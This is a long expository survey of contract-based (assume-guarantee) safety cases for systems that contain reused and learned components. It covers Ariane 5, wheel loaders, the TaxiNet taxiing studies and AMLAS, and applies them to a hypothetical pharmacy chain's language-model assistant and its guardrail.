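| Link | Customers write in English | The text that the guardrail screens is in English | Pharmacy chain |
| Link | The guardrail blocks every dosing request about a restricted drug | No request about a restricted drug reaches the model | Pharmacy chain |
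| Link | Every dose the model gives is the label dose | Every dose on the screen is the label dose | Pharmacy chain |

The chain has to write four of the six. The three links need arguments even though they look obvious, because each can fail. A customer may write in English, but the application may attach a Polish leaflet to her question before the guardrail screens it. The guardrail may block every restricted request it receives, but a "Try again" button may send the question straight to the model. The two makers may also have different lists of restricted drugs, which is the pharmacy's version of partitions p and q. And the model may give the full label dose, but the web page may cut off the last line, "no more than eight tablets in 24 hours".

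The assistant's own module is harder because it has to show that the label dose is not dangerous, and the usual dose of some painkillers is dangerous for a customer with kidney disease. The chain must either add an assumption, perhaps that these customers speak to a pharmacist first, or redesign the assistant to ask about kidney disease. Neither supplier has promised anything about this, and the table does not show the gap. A pharmacist who read the module would probably notice it, but a contract specialist might not.

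If the chain replaces its guardrail, the new maker supplies a guardrail module and the chain rewrites the two links that involve the guardrail. The modules for the base model and the assistant do not change, unless the new guardrail comes with a condition that only customers can meet.

### What the method proves about the system

McGeorge and Glomsrud write that the component modules and refinement modules together are enough to justify confidence in the system's guarantees. This is correct if the theorem's conditions hold, and the method then justifies more than the links. But the system claim is still conditional on the system's assumptions. One of the pharmacy's assumptions is that customers write in English, and none of its six modules shows that they do.

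The method also takes the choice of guarantee as given. Nešić and colleagues divide a safety case into two claims: that the safety requirements cover the hazards, and that the system meets the requirements. Contracts deal only with the second. In their example, Scania's fuel display, the system contract says that the display is within 7% of the actual fuel volume when the ignition is on. If the reading is too high, the driver may run out of fuel in traffic, which stops the engine and cuts the heavy truck's power steering. The contracts can support the claim that the display is accurate to within 7%, but not the claim that this is accurate enough to keep drivers from running out. Nešić and colleagues expect the evidence for claims like the latter to be a manual review in most cases.

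They are more relaxed about the links. They found that in Scania's documents the two statements in a link were usually identical, or one obviously followed from the other. Yet their example of an obvious pair matches a guarantee that one component transmits the fuel estimate every 90 milliseconds with an assumption that another receives it every 60. As printed, the guarantee does not satisfy the assumption. This may only be a slip in a simplified example, but three authors writing about this kind of check missed it, which is a good reason to give every link its own argument, however obvious it looks.

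Nešić and colleagues consider the evidence about single components the hardest to produce. In practice, most of it comes from testing, which cannot prove that a component has no faults. With a language model or a guardrail, this also affects the links. A guardrail that blocks 99.5% of restricted requests does not support the assumption that none reach the model. If the pharmacy's customers make 1,000 such requests a week, about five get through. The model's maker would have to state how many are tolerable, and the chain would have to show that the number stays below that limit.

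McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that experts must judge whether the contracts are sufficient and supply the reasoning and evidence inside every component module and refinement module. Experts must also check the structure of the contracts beforehand, because that structure then serves as trusted evidence in the safety case. Nearly all of the substance therefore comes from experts, while the contracts provide a list of what needs an argument, which is complete only if the contracts are complete.

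### Hazards that come from interaction

In this method, each module is about the system, one component or one link. Critics can object that no module is specifically about hazards arising from the interaction of several components.

Suppose a customer has been prescribed co-codamol, a painkiller that contains codeine and paracetamol, and it is on the chain's restricted list. She asks how many tablets she can take, and the guardrail blocks the question before it reaches the model. She then asks how much paracetamol she can take. Paracetamol is not restricted, so the guardrail passes the question, and the model gives the label dose. She takes that dose as well as her co-codamol, which adds up to a paracetamol overdose. Both components met their contracts, but the guardrail made things worse by blocking the first question, because this removed information the model needed to answer the second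 one safely.

This hazard belongs in the assistant's module and makes that module wrong, since a label dose has turned out to be dangerous. But nothing in the structure would prompt the module's author to think of the hazard, because the guardrail's contract and the model's contract both look fine.

McGeorge and Glomsrud reply that safety emerges at the system level from the components' properties and interactions. In their account, the component contracts capture the properties and the refinements capture the interactions. To show that the contracts are complete, they rely on a companion paper about an autonomous ferry. That paper combines contracts with simulation and, they say, also covers interaction and emergent behaviour.

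The first part of this reply works only for interactions that somebody has written down as an assumption. Neither of the pharmacy's suppliers assumed the model would see blocked questions, so there is no link to check. The reply therefore depends on the simulations. A ferry's designers can simulate currents and other ships with physical models, but the pharmacy chain would have to simulate customers, including the one who asks about her two painkillers in separate questions.

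Another option is to give interactions their own module. In *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, Bates, Bate and colleagues compare two safety case layouts for the software that releases and jettisons an aircraft's missiles and fuel tanks. One layout spreads the arguments about interactions over the component modules. The other collects them in a single module, and the component modules rely on its top claim that there are no hazardous interactions between modules. Bates and colleagues prefer the single module because it leaves fewer dependencies between the other modules. They would support its top claim by arguing that the contracts governing the interactions are correct, complete and valid, but they don't explain how to show this. The single module therefore doesn't make it any easier to know that the list of interactions is complete.

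It would still be worth having in the pharmacy's case, because it gives the chain a place to put tests of the whole assistant. Nešić and colleagues instead write that contracts remove the need for integration testing, so testing the separate components is enough. This follows from their theorem if the contracts mention everything that matters. That condition may nearly hold for a fuel display, where the components mostly pass one number along, but it does not hold for the pharmacy's assistant. The guardrail and the model would each pass their own tests, and the chain would find the overdose only by running a conversation through both that asks about co-codamol and then about paracetamol.

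## Stating assumptions for a system not yet known

The pharmacy chain could compare its suppliers' promises with each other and with its own website. The guardrail's maker wrote its assumptions before it had any customers, so it had no system to check them against. The car and rail industries have standards for this situation, which require the provider to write down its assumptions and leave the integrator to show that they hold.

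### Cars and railways

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, uses the term *safety element out of context* for a component that a provider develops before there is a vehicle to put it in. Normally, engineers start from a function of the vehicle, such as braking, work out what could go wrong, and derive safety requirements for each part. Without a vehicle, the provider has to assume those requirements and the design of whatever will surround the component, then develop the component as if both were real. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, describes this process under the 2011 edition of the standard.

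The integrator later compares the assumed requirements with the actual ones and checks that the other assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the integrator analyses its impact and may have to change the component or the vehicle. Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, note that the standard recognises the need to manage mismatched assumptions but gives no guidance on how.

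EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, has stricter rules for tracking assumptions. A product's safety case must list its *safety-related application conditions*, the rules that anyone using the product has to follow. For each condition of each product that a larger system relies on, the larger system's safety case must either show that the system fulfils the condition or carry it forward as one of its own. Some researchers now propose such conditions for frontier AI models.

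Suppose a signalling firm buys an axle counter, which counts wheels into and out of a stretch of track to detect whether a train is there. After a fault, staff reset the counter to zero. If a train is standing on the track at the time, the track will then appear empty. The maker therefore requires staff to confirm that the track is clear before a reset. The signalling firm cannot meet this condition with equipment, so it passes the condition to the railway, which adds it to the rule book and trains staff to follow it. If the railway cannot meet the condition, the maker's safety case does not cover the railway's use of the counter. The railway then needs either a different counter or another safeguard with its own safety argument, such as making the first train after a reset run slowly.

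Carrying a condition forward works here because the organisation that finally receives it can order its staff to meet it. The pharmacy chain could carry "customers write in English" forward only to its customers, whom it does not train or supervise.

### Strong and weak contracts

If a provider with many possible customers makes every assumption compulsory, few integrators can use the component, but if it leaves assumptions out, some of its guarantees will be false. To deal with this, Šljivo and his co-authors divide contracts into *strong* ones, which must hold wherever anyone uses the component, and *weak* ones, which have to hold only in some of those places. An integrator must not use the component where a strong assumption fails, but if a weak assumption fails, the integrator loses only the guarantee attached to it.

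A weak guarantee also depends on the strong assumptions. If A stands for the strong assumptions, B for a weak assumption and H for its guarantee, the component M must satisfy M ∩ A ∩ B ⊆ H. The guardrail's maker could state "every question passes through the guardrail" as a strong assumption, then offer one weak contract for English and another for Polish, with a shorter list of drugs. A chain with no Polish-speaking customers could ignore the Polish contract.

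Šljivo and colleagues tried this on wheel loaders, the construction machines that lift material with a bucket on an arm. Their component moves the arm to a preset position when the driver presses a button. They specified it without a particular machine in mind, then integrated it into two. One was a giant loader for closed construction sites, and the other was a small loader that often works outside them. The six contracts, slightly simplified, fared as follows:

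| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee | Giant loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong 1 | The speed limit for using the function is set to 20 km/h or less | The function switches off above that limit | Met, at 20 km/h | Met, at 10 km/h |
| Strong 2 | The control lever's signal stays in range | The function switches off if another input is out of range or the driver moves the lever | Met | Met |
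| Strong 3 | A timer is set to between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's full raising time | The function switches off if a movement takes longer | Met | Met |
| Weak 4 | The angle sensor and the stored position never give a wrong value | The component never sends a wrong movement command | Not met | Not met |
| Weak 5 | The button sends no false request, and the lever's signal is never missing | The function is never active when it should not be | Met | Met |
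| Weak 6 | The sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians and the hydraulics to 0.01, and the stored position adds no error | The arm stops within 0.04 radians of its target | Not met | Met |

The integrators could reuse the component, its tests and its failure analysis, and the argument for the three strong contracts was the same for both machines. The argument about accuracy was useful only for the small loader, which had a better angle sensor and a code that detects errors in the stored position. The giant loader worked on closed sites at tasks that needed little precision, so Šljivo and colleagues treated accuracy there as a matter of quality, not safety. Neither machine met Weak 4, which would have been too expensive to meet even for the small loader.

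People still had to match the assumed requirements to the real ones and decide by inspection whether the contracts were enough. This matters because the giant loader's safety argument also omits the requirement that the function stop if a movement takes too long. That requirement was meant to limit leaks of hydraulic oil, which can catch fire, and Šljivo and colleagues do not explain why the larger machine doesn't need it. The timer's contract still holds, but the argument does not connect it to the leak.

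### Why a list of assumptions is never known to be complete

The wheel-loader method works if the six contracts mention everything that matters. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, argue that a provider cannot know this. They use the example of a fuel gauge in a heavy vehicle, and their argument has four steps:

1. Whether a component's behaviour is dangerous depends on the system. Software that estimates the fuel level has no mass or energy. It becomes dangerous only when a wrong estimate misleads the driver of a heavy vehicle, as with Scania's fuel display.
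2. A provider that does not know the system can therefore only guess which guarantees its customers will need. Some components briefly stop the processor from responding to interrupts, the signals that demand its immediate attention. This is unremarkable in one system and important in another, so the provider may not think to mention it.
3. Nobody can show that a list of assumptions is complete. A mathematical proof applies to a model of the world, and it is impossible to prove that the model does not oversimplify. Nor can developers reliably list everything their software relies on.
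4. An integrator that has discharged every listed assumption therefore cannot conclude that the component is safe in its system. It has to analyse the hazards of that system itself.

The third step also applies to the integrator, whose analysis may miss something too. The conclusion still holds because the integrator can at least examine the actual vehicle and its use, while the provider has to imagine them. But the analysis uses up some of the time and money that buying a finished component was supposed to save.

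Graydon and Bate do say where to look. From the ways in which software is known to fail, they derive five kinds of property that contracts should cover. The last column gives possible equivalents for the pharmacy's guardrail:

| Kind of property | Fuel gauge | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The sensor reader converts a voltage into a level from 0 to 100% | It blocks dosing requests about restricted drugs |
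| Resources | The program takes up at most 4 KiB of memory | It runs on one graphics processor |
| Timing | An update takes at most 1 millisecond | It gives a verdict within half a second |
| Platform | The computer has a single processor | The chain runs the version that the maker tested |
| Failure | The component does not overwrite other components' memory | It blocks the question if it cannot reach a verdict |

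Some of these guarantees are hard to carry over to another system. The 1-millisecond limit assumes a named compiler and processor, a clock speed of 200 ± 4 MHz, disabled caches and no interruptions. Few customers will have exactly this setup. Engineers have to repeat even functional tests when they recompile the software for another computer, because the compiler can introduce faults. By this reasoning, the unit tests in the wheel-loader study carry over only if both machines run the same compiled program on the same kind of controller.

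### Words that change meaning

Readers can also misunderstand an assumption that is listed. Graydon and Bate imagine a contract for the fuel sensor's software that a reasonable person takes to mean "no output if the hardware fails", when the software outputs its highest value. The safety analysis would then miss that the gauge could read full when the tank is empty.

Part of the cause is that organisations define their terms for their own systems and under their own standards. Graydon and Bate note that standards define "safety" and "fault" differently. Many standards also rate components by *safety integrity level*, a grade for how rigorously their makers must develop and check them. But because developers and assessors can often agree on their own means of compliance, a buyer cannot tell from the grade alone what they did.

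Conmy and Bate describe a case where nobody has made a mistake. One component needs "guaranteed secure communication", and another comes with evidence that it provides a particular security method. Someone who understands both has to decide whether that method is secure enough for the first component. Similarly, the guardrail's maker may not count "How long does morphine last?" as a dosing request, while a pharmacist knows that the customer is deciding when to take the next tablet. Writing the contract in formal notation would not settle this, because someone would still have to define a dosing request.

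### Possible remedies

Graydon and Bate would label every contract with the confidence it deserves and its status, such as "design target" or "confirmed". They would also split a component's safety argument into two parts. The first, which an assessor checks once, covers what stays the same, such as whether the test plan covers the requirements. The second is a template with gaps for the test results from the integrator's own system. This would help an integrator avoid mistaking an estimate for a promise, but it would not reveal an assumption nobody has thought of.

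Šljivo, Jaradat and colleagues, in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, check whether contracts are complete only against a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to the failures that could cause it. Their example is an aircraft's brakes, which must respond within 10 milliseconds. They use the fault tree to derive limits on the delay in each part of the system. They then have to add assumptions about the processor and the compiler, which they say such an analysis can easily omit. The example therefore shows that contracts can cover the whole fault tree and still be incomplete.

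*A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2016), a later wheel-loader study, offers a better answer. The provider lists the kinds of failure it considered for each input and makes it a strong assumption that no others occur. For the button that starts the arm, the analysis considered a missing request and a false one, but not a request with a wrong value. The integrator can check this assumption and, if the button can send wrong values, will know that the analysis cannot be reused as it stands.

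The approach still requires a list of the ways an input can go wrong, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The researchers worked from an abstracted model of the loader, without its code, and could not fully establish that their rules were correct and complete. A handful of failure types may be enough for a button, but it is much less clear what the list would include for a paragraph of text from a customer.

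Another way is to need fewer assumptions. Šljivo, Jaradat and colleagues recommend a *safety kernel*, a small, independent mechanism that guards against the worst failures of the complicated parts. The pharmacy could have a short program compare every dose in an answer with a table of maximum doses. It would catch "take 40 tablets" if it could identify the drug and the number. It would not help the customer who takes paracetamol on top of her co-codamol, because each dose is within its own limit.

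### The loss of Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996 and broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software in the guidance units, which the project had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

One part of this software aligned the units before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because this had allowed Ariane 4 crews to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, but Ariane 5 did not need it. The alignment code calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded this limit. The conversion failed and the backup unit shut down. The active unit ran the same software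 and shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer interpreted the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They had found seven variables at risk but protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, which also did not state any limits on the unit's use. The Inquiry Board wrote that declaring such limits "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device". It also recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in all flight software, check them against the equipment's restrictions, and put trajectory data into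 specifications and tests.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the error behind the Ariane 5 crash a "reuse specification error". Ariane 4's flight path had kept the horizontal bias within its limit, but the code did not state that limit for whoever reused it. They propose a precondition on the conversion routine, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, and argue that contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash. In their view, tests might have triggered the assertion and, more importantly, any competent review team would have checked whether every call satisfied the precondition.

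Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replies that many steps would each have had to go right for a contract to prevent the failure. The engineers thought an overflow improbable, so they might have omitted the precondition or written it wrongly. Jézéquel and Meyer's version takes an integer as its input, but the rocket's software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the check would have come too late. It also has no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same failure. Even with a correct precondition, reviewers at the guidance unit's supplier would have needed the trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out.

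Jézéquel and Meyer are right that the limit should have been stated, as the Inquiry Board also concluded, but Garlington is right that stating it would not have been enough. Meyer himself wrote in a June 2000 newsgroup post that the article's point was not that Eiffel, his programming language, "would by itself have avoided the bug". Discharging the assumption required someone to compare the limit in the supplier's software with the new rocket's trajectory, and the specification included neither the limit nor the trajectory.

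Graydon and Bate cite Ariane 5 as an accident caused by a failure to record and account for assumptions. The accident supports their conclusion better than it supports their claim that developers cannot list what their software relies on, because the engineers had listed the variable that overflowed but did not reconsider it for the new rocket.

A strong contract might have helped, because the integrator could not have used the unit without showing that the value stayed within the limit. But the people checking this might have been the same people who had decided that the trajectory did not matter. Contracts derived from a failure analysis seem less likely to have helped. The Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures, against which a backup unit is a sensible defence. An analysis that did the same would probably have missed a software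 fault that disabled both units at once.

The Inquiry Board was more confident that the failure would have appeared on the ground if the supplier had tested the guidance unit with simulated signals from the predicted flight, whether or not anyone had written down the limit. But this test would also have required the Ariane 5 trajectory. For an equivalent test, the pharmacy chain would need a realistic set of customers' questions, which it will not have until customers start using the assistant.

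## Contracts for neural networks in physical systems

Ariane 5's specification was missing one number, which an engineer could have worked out from the code. But a neural network's makers choose a structure and then adjust a very large number of numerical weights until the network's answers match a set of labelled examples, and none of those weights is a condition of use that someone could copy into a contract. Engineers have nevertheless tried to write contracts for networks that help steer cars and aircraft, and their work is an important precedent for contracts about language models.

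### Why a learned component resists an ordinary contract

A programmer can completely specify the correct output of a routine that converts milligrams into tablets, but nobody can do this for a routine that recognises stop signs. One frame from an HD camera contains over six million numbers, and no one knows a rule that picks out the frames with a stop sign in them. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that machine learning replaces the detailed specification with a representative set of examples. Some unknown function f gives the right label for every image. Training searches for a function h that approximates f on the examples, and developers hope that h will also approximate f on other images.

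This weakens both parts of a contract. The maker can count how often h labels test images correctly, which supports the guarantee "it detects 95% of stop signs" but not "it detects stop signs". The assumption is weakened more. The 95% applies to images like those in the test, but that description does not define a set of behaviours, because nobody can say for certain whether a given image fits it.

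Mathematical proof helps a little. For some networks, a computer can prove that changing a particular image by less than a certain amount will not alter the network's answer. But Paterson and colleagues note that such proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry, and that a limit on pixel changes may not correspond to anything meaningful on a road.

### Two ways to argue about the whole system

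*Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) presents two GSN patterns for a vehicle that contains a neural network.

In the *modular* pattern, engineers choose a property φ that the network should have. They show that the vehicle is safe, assuming nothing about the network except φ, and then show separately that the real network has φ. In contract terms, φ is a guarantee for the network and an assumption for the rest of the vehicle.

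In the *holistic* pattern, engineers analyse the real network together with a model of the vehicle and its sensors, and make no separate claim about the network. In both patterns, they must also argue that their model of the vehicle and sensors is accurate.

Kaur and colleagues apply the holistic pattern to a model racing car that drives along an empty hallway at up to 5 metres per second. A laser scanner measures the distance to the walls along 1,081 beams, and a small network turns these distances into steering commands. The tool Verisig checks that the car never touches a wall when it starts from any of the chosen positions. This check is possible because the network is small and the positions of the walls are known, so trigonometry gives the length of every beam.

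Their modular example is a car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary car on a desert highway. The car depends entirely on a network that reads camera images until it is within 30 metres, when it also uses radar. The property φ is that the network never misclassifies the stationary car. To support φ, engineers search for images that the network misclassifies. Searching all possible images is impractical, so they vary only the position of the stationary car and use a simpler function that approximates the network. The argument therefore also needs the claim that the simpler function misclassifies every image that the network misclassifies. Kaur and colleagues leave this claim unsupported. They present both cases as illustrations and do not try to show that either car is safe.

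In 2020 the choice between the patterns depended largely on the tools, which could verify the whole loop for small networks that act as controllers but not for networks that read camera images. For those, engineers had to search for failures instead. One obstacle is that no formula gives the image a camera will record from a given position. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, call this a central challenge for verifying vision-based systems. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) avoids the problem for a taxiing aircraft by using a second network to generate the camera images. This extends the holistic pattern to cameras, but engineers must show that the generated images resemble real ones in every respect that affects the first network.

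The patterns also divide the work differently when an integrator buys its network. Under the modular pattern, the provider can collect evidence for φ without having seen the vehicle. A holistic analysis covers one vehicle, so another integrator would have to repeat it. The modular pattern is therefore more useful for trade in components, provided that someone can say what φ should be. Kaur and colleagues list this as an open problem for networks that process images.

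### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate the property instead of guessing it. Their example is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle relative to it. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

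Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for failures of Boeing's taxiing system as a whole and used them to retrain the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead leave the camera and the network out of their analysis and ask which estimates the rest of the system can tolerate.

In the simplest version, the aircraft's position is left, centre or right, and its heading is left, straight or right. That gives nine possible estimates, but the controller has only three commands:

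| Command | Estimates that produce it (position, heading) |
|---|---|
| Go straight | Centre, straight; left, heading right; right, heading left |
| Turn left | Right, straight; right, heading right; centre, heading right |
| Turn right | Left, straight; left, heading left; centre, heading left |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Build a model of the controller and the aircraft's motion in which the network may give any of the nine estimates at any time. Mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
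2. Work backwards from these failures and forbid each estimate after which the network could no longer prevent one.
3. Allow everything else. The result is a small state machine that accepts exactly the permitted sequences of estimates.

When the aircraft is on the right and heading right, the only safe command is to turn left, because going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would turn it too far. The network may therefore give any of the three estimates that produce a left turn, even though only one of them is correct.

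Păsăreanu and colleagues call the result the *weakest assumption*, because it requires no more of the network than safety does. Write M for the controller and aircraft, P for the safety property, N for any camera and network, and A for the weakest assumption. Then

M ∥ N ⊨ P if and only if N ⊨ A

where ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies". This answers one of Graydon and Bate's objections, that a provider can only guess which guarantees its customers will need. Here the integrator works out the guarantee from its own system and can give it to any provider.

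The calculation is also fast. In the simplest version, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, and a laptop finds the 7-state assumption in under a tenth of a second. With 101 positions instead of three, the network has 303 possible estimates, the model has 92,709 states, and the assumption has 301. The calculation then takes about 82 seconds. The size of the network does not affect the time, because the network is not part of the calculation.

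For the same reason, the calculation does not show that TaxiNet meets the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal check infeasible because it would require a model of the network, the camera and everything that could affect the image. They suggest two substitutes.

Engineers can test the network on labelled images against rules such as "if the aircraft is on the right and heading right, the estimate must be one of these three". A network that always obeyed these rules would meet the weakest assumption, but tests can only cover a sample of images. The study's industrial partner uses the rules to help work out the network's requirements.

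The other is to check the estimates while the aircraft is moving and stop the aircraft when they leave the permitted sequences. The aircraft's true position is not available, so this monitor has only the estimates to work from. In the simplest version, the monitor's seven states match the seven safe combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. The monitor can track which combination the aircraft is in because every command in the model moves it in exactly one way, so past commands determine where it is. A real aircraft may drift in a crosswind, and the monitor would then compare the estimates with the wrong position. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their guarantee as strong, and it holds however badly the network performs, but it depends on the aircraft moving exactly as the model predicts.

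The monitor may also stop the aircraft too often. The safety property allows this because a stopped aircraft satisfies it, just as a guardrail that blocks every question meets its contract. To estimate how often this would happen, Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to measure which estimates the network gave for each true position. In their published figures, the network recognised an aircraft in the centre 96.2% of the time, but when the aircraft was on the left, it estimated "centre" 68.1% of the time. With both a more accurate and a less accurate version of the network, the probability that the monitor has intervened approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though it rises much more slowly with the more accurate version.

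### Bright light, dark light and new places

The weakest assumption separates safe estimates from unsafe ones but doesn't show how much danger the aircraft is in when the network violates it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) identifies this limitation in contracts for learned components generally and uses probabilities instead. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) had already used probabilities, replacing the camera and network with a table of how often each true state leads to each estimate.

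Watson and colleagues make separate tables for bright and dark images, because TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images and only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 time steps each. These are the worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight:

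| Light in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled in one table | 30.7% |

A provider that tested on the mixed images would publish a failure rate of about 31%. That figure is ten times too high for an airport where aircraft taxi only in bright light and far too low for one where they taxi in the dark. Separate figures for each lighting condition work like the weak contracts for the wheel loader, since each integrator can use the figure whose assumption it can discharge.

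Watson and colleagues also have a rule for light that changes unpredictably. Suppose an aircraft that starts a bright or dark stretch in a position meeting a certain condition has a failure probability of at most ε during that stretch, and still meets the condition at the end if it has not failed. The probability of failure over k stretches in any order is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 3%, the limit for 20 stretches is about 46%. The true figure may be lower, but a small failure probability per stretch does not guarantee safety over a working day.

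These calculations treat the measured frequencies as the true probabilities. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises Watson and colleagues' approach for lacking "finite-sample coverage guarantees", meaning guarantees that hold when derived from a limited number of examples.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, deal with this by using a range for each probability, with wider ranges when there is less data. They also measure whether the assumption still holds in a new place, which is the question an integrator has to answer. Their method has three stages:

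1. In the original environment, they record how often each true state leads to each estimate and calculate a range for every frequency.
2. They calculate the lowest probability of success that any frequencies within these ranges could produce.
3. In the new environment, they collect more runs and calculate how probable it is, given this data, that the new frequencies lie within the old ranges.

The result is a statement with two probabilities, such as "we are 75% confident that the system succeeds at least 58% of the time".

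In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The second stage gave a lower bound of 58% on the success rate, although the vehicle reached the target in every run in the original environment. Peper and colleagues then applied the third stage to four new sets of runs from that environment and to ten altered environments in which the estimates had a systematic error. The third stage gave a confidence between 65% and 78% for the original environment and zero for all ten altered ones, where the vehicle reached the target in at most 50.5% of runs.

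The separation is clean partly because the experiment left out smaller errors, which the researchers could not definitely class as inside or outside the original ranges. An integrator is more likely to encounter these smaller errors than a vehicle that suddenly fails half the time. The overall confidence is also the median over all the vehicle's possible positions, so it can be high while the assumption fails in almost half of them. Peper and colleagues chose the median because positions with little data made the worst case uninformative. But to discharge an assumption, an integrator also needs to know whether it holds in rarely visited positions.

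### From a vehicle's hazards to a network's training data

The taxiing studies start from a safety property that somebody has already chosen. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers how engineers get from a vehicle's hazards to requirements for the network, and from there to its data. Its name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Its six stages deal with the scope of the safety claim, the requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment, and each has a GSN pattern. Paterson and colleagues' 2025 account of the method uses the example of a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs:

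| Level | What the engineers require |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | It stops at stop signs |
| Sign detector | It detects any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it; it reports a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames; it places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Network | A score called mean average precision is at least 0.90, in all the stated conditions |
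| Data | The signs are ones found on UK roads, each type appears equally often, and there are examples of every viable combination of conditions |

The requirements at each level depend on facts from the level above. The 80 metres, for example, depends on how fast the car may be going and how well it brakes on a bad road. A provider that sold the detector without a particular car in mind would have to assume values for both.

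The stated conditions come from the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. In the example, engineers grade rain, fog and glare angle on four levels each, and daylight, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden on three levels each. This gives 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). Anyone can check whether the training data includes medium fog with a half-hidden sign. It is harder to establish whether six features are enough, and Paterson and colleagues say that researchers are still working on how to assure that an operational design domain is complete.

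Meaning can also get lost between levels. "Any stop sign in 95% of frames" could mean that the detector finds each sign in 95% of the frames that show it, which gives the car many chances to notice it. It could also mean 95% of all frames combined, in which case a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors into one score for a whole set of images, so a network could score well and still never detect a particular sign. Paterson and colleagues do require engineers to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies the three requirements for the detector.

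In the deployment stage, engineers keep a log of assumptions whose failure could make the network unsafe. It covers the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the network's likely inputs. In the example, the car's computer needs a compressed version of the network with less precise weights, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer. The log serves much the same purpose as a railway product's safety application conditions, but the same project team usually writes the log and discharges its assumptions.

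*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the machine-learning component of a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. According to Paterson and colleagues, this independent study highlighted the importance of context and safety requirements, especially in combination with simulation. They also list ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles, among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

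Another project applied AMLAS to software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once the software was in use, the project found that it could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. The requirement to detect cancers was therefore not enough, and the project had to re-examine its list of hazards, which, like a list of assumptions, can never be known to be complete.

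### What carries over to language models

AMLAS is mainly for conventional networks, such as image classifiers, and Paterson and colleagues say that large language models are not its primary concern. The weakest-assumption method does not depend on the type of network, but it needs a manageable list of outputs, a model of what happens after each one, and a clearly defined failure to work back from.

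Part of the pharmacy's assistant could meet these conditions. Suppose the assistant can put medicines in a customer's basket, and the chain wants no order to contain more than two packs of paracetamol. The basket is a simple program, so the chain can calculate what it must require of the model. The model may add at most two packs to a basket without paracetamol, one if the basket already has one, and none if it has two. As with the aircraft, the permitted action depends on what has happened before. The chain doesn't need to understand anything the model writes to the customer between changes to the basket.

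The method is much less useful for the advice itself, because the outcome depends on what the customer does. The taxiing study used a model to predict where a left turn would take the aircraft, but the chain has no comparable model of what a customer will do after reading "no more than eight tablets in 24 hours".

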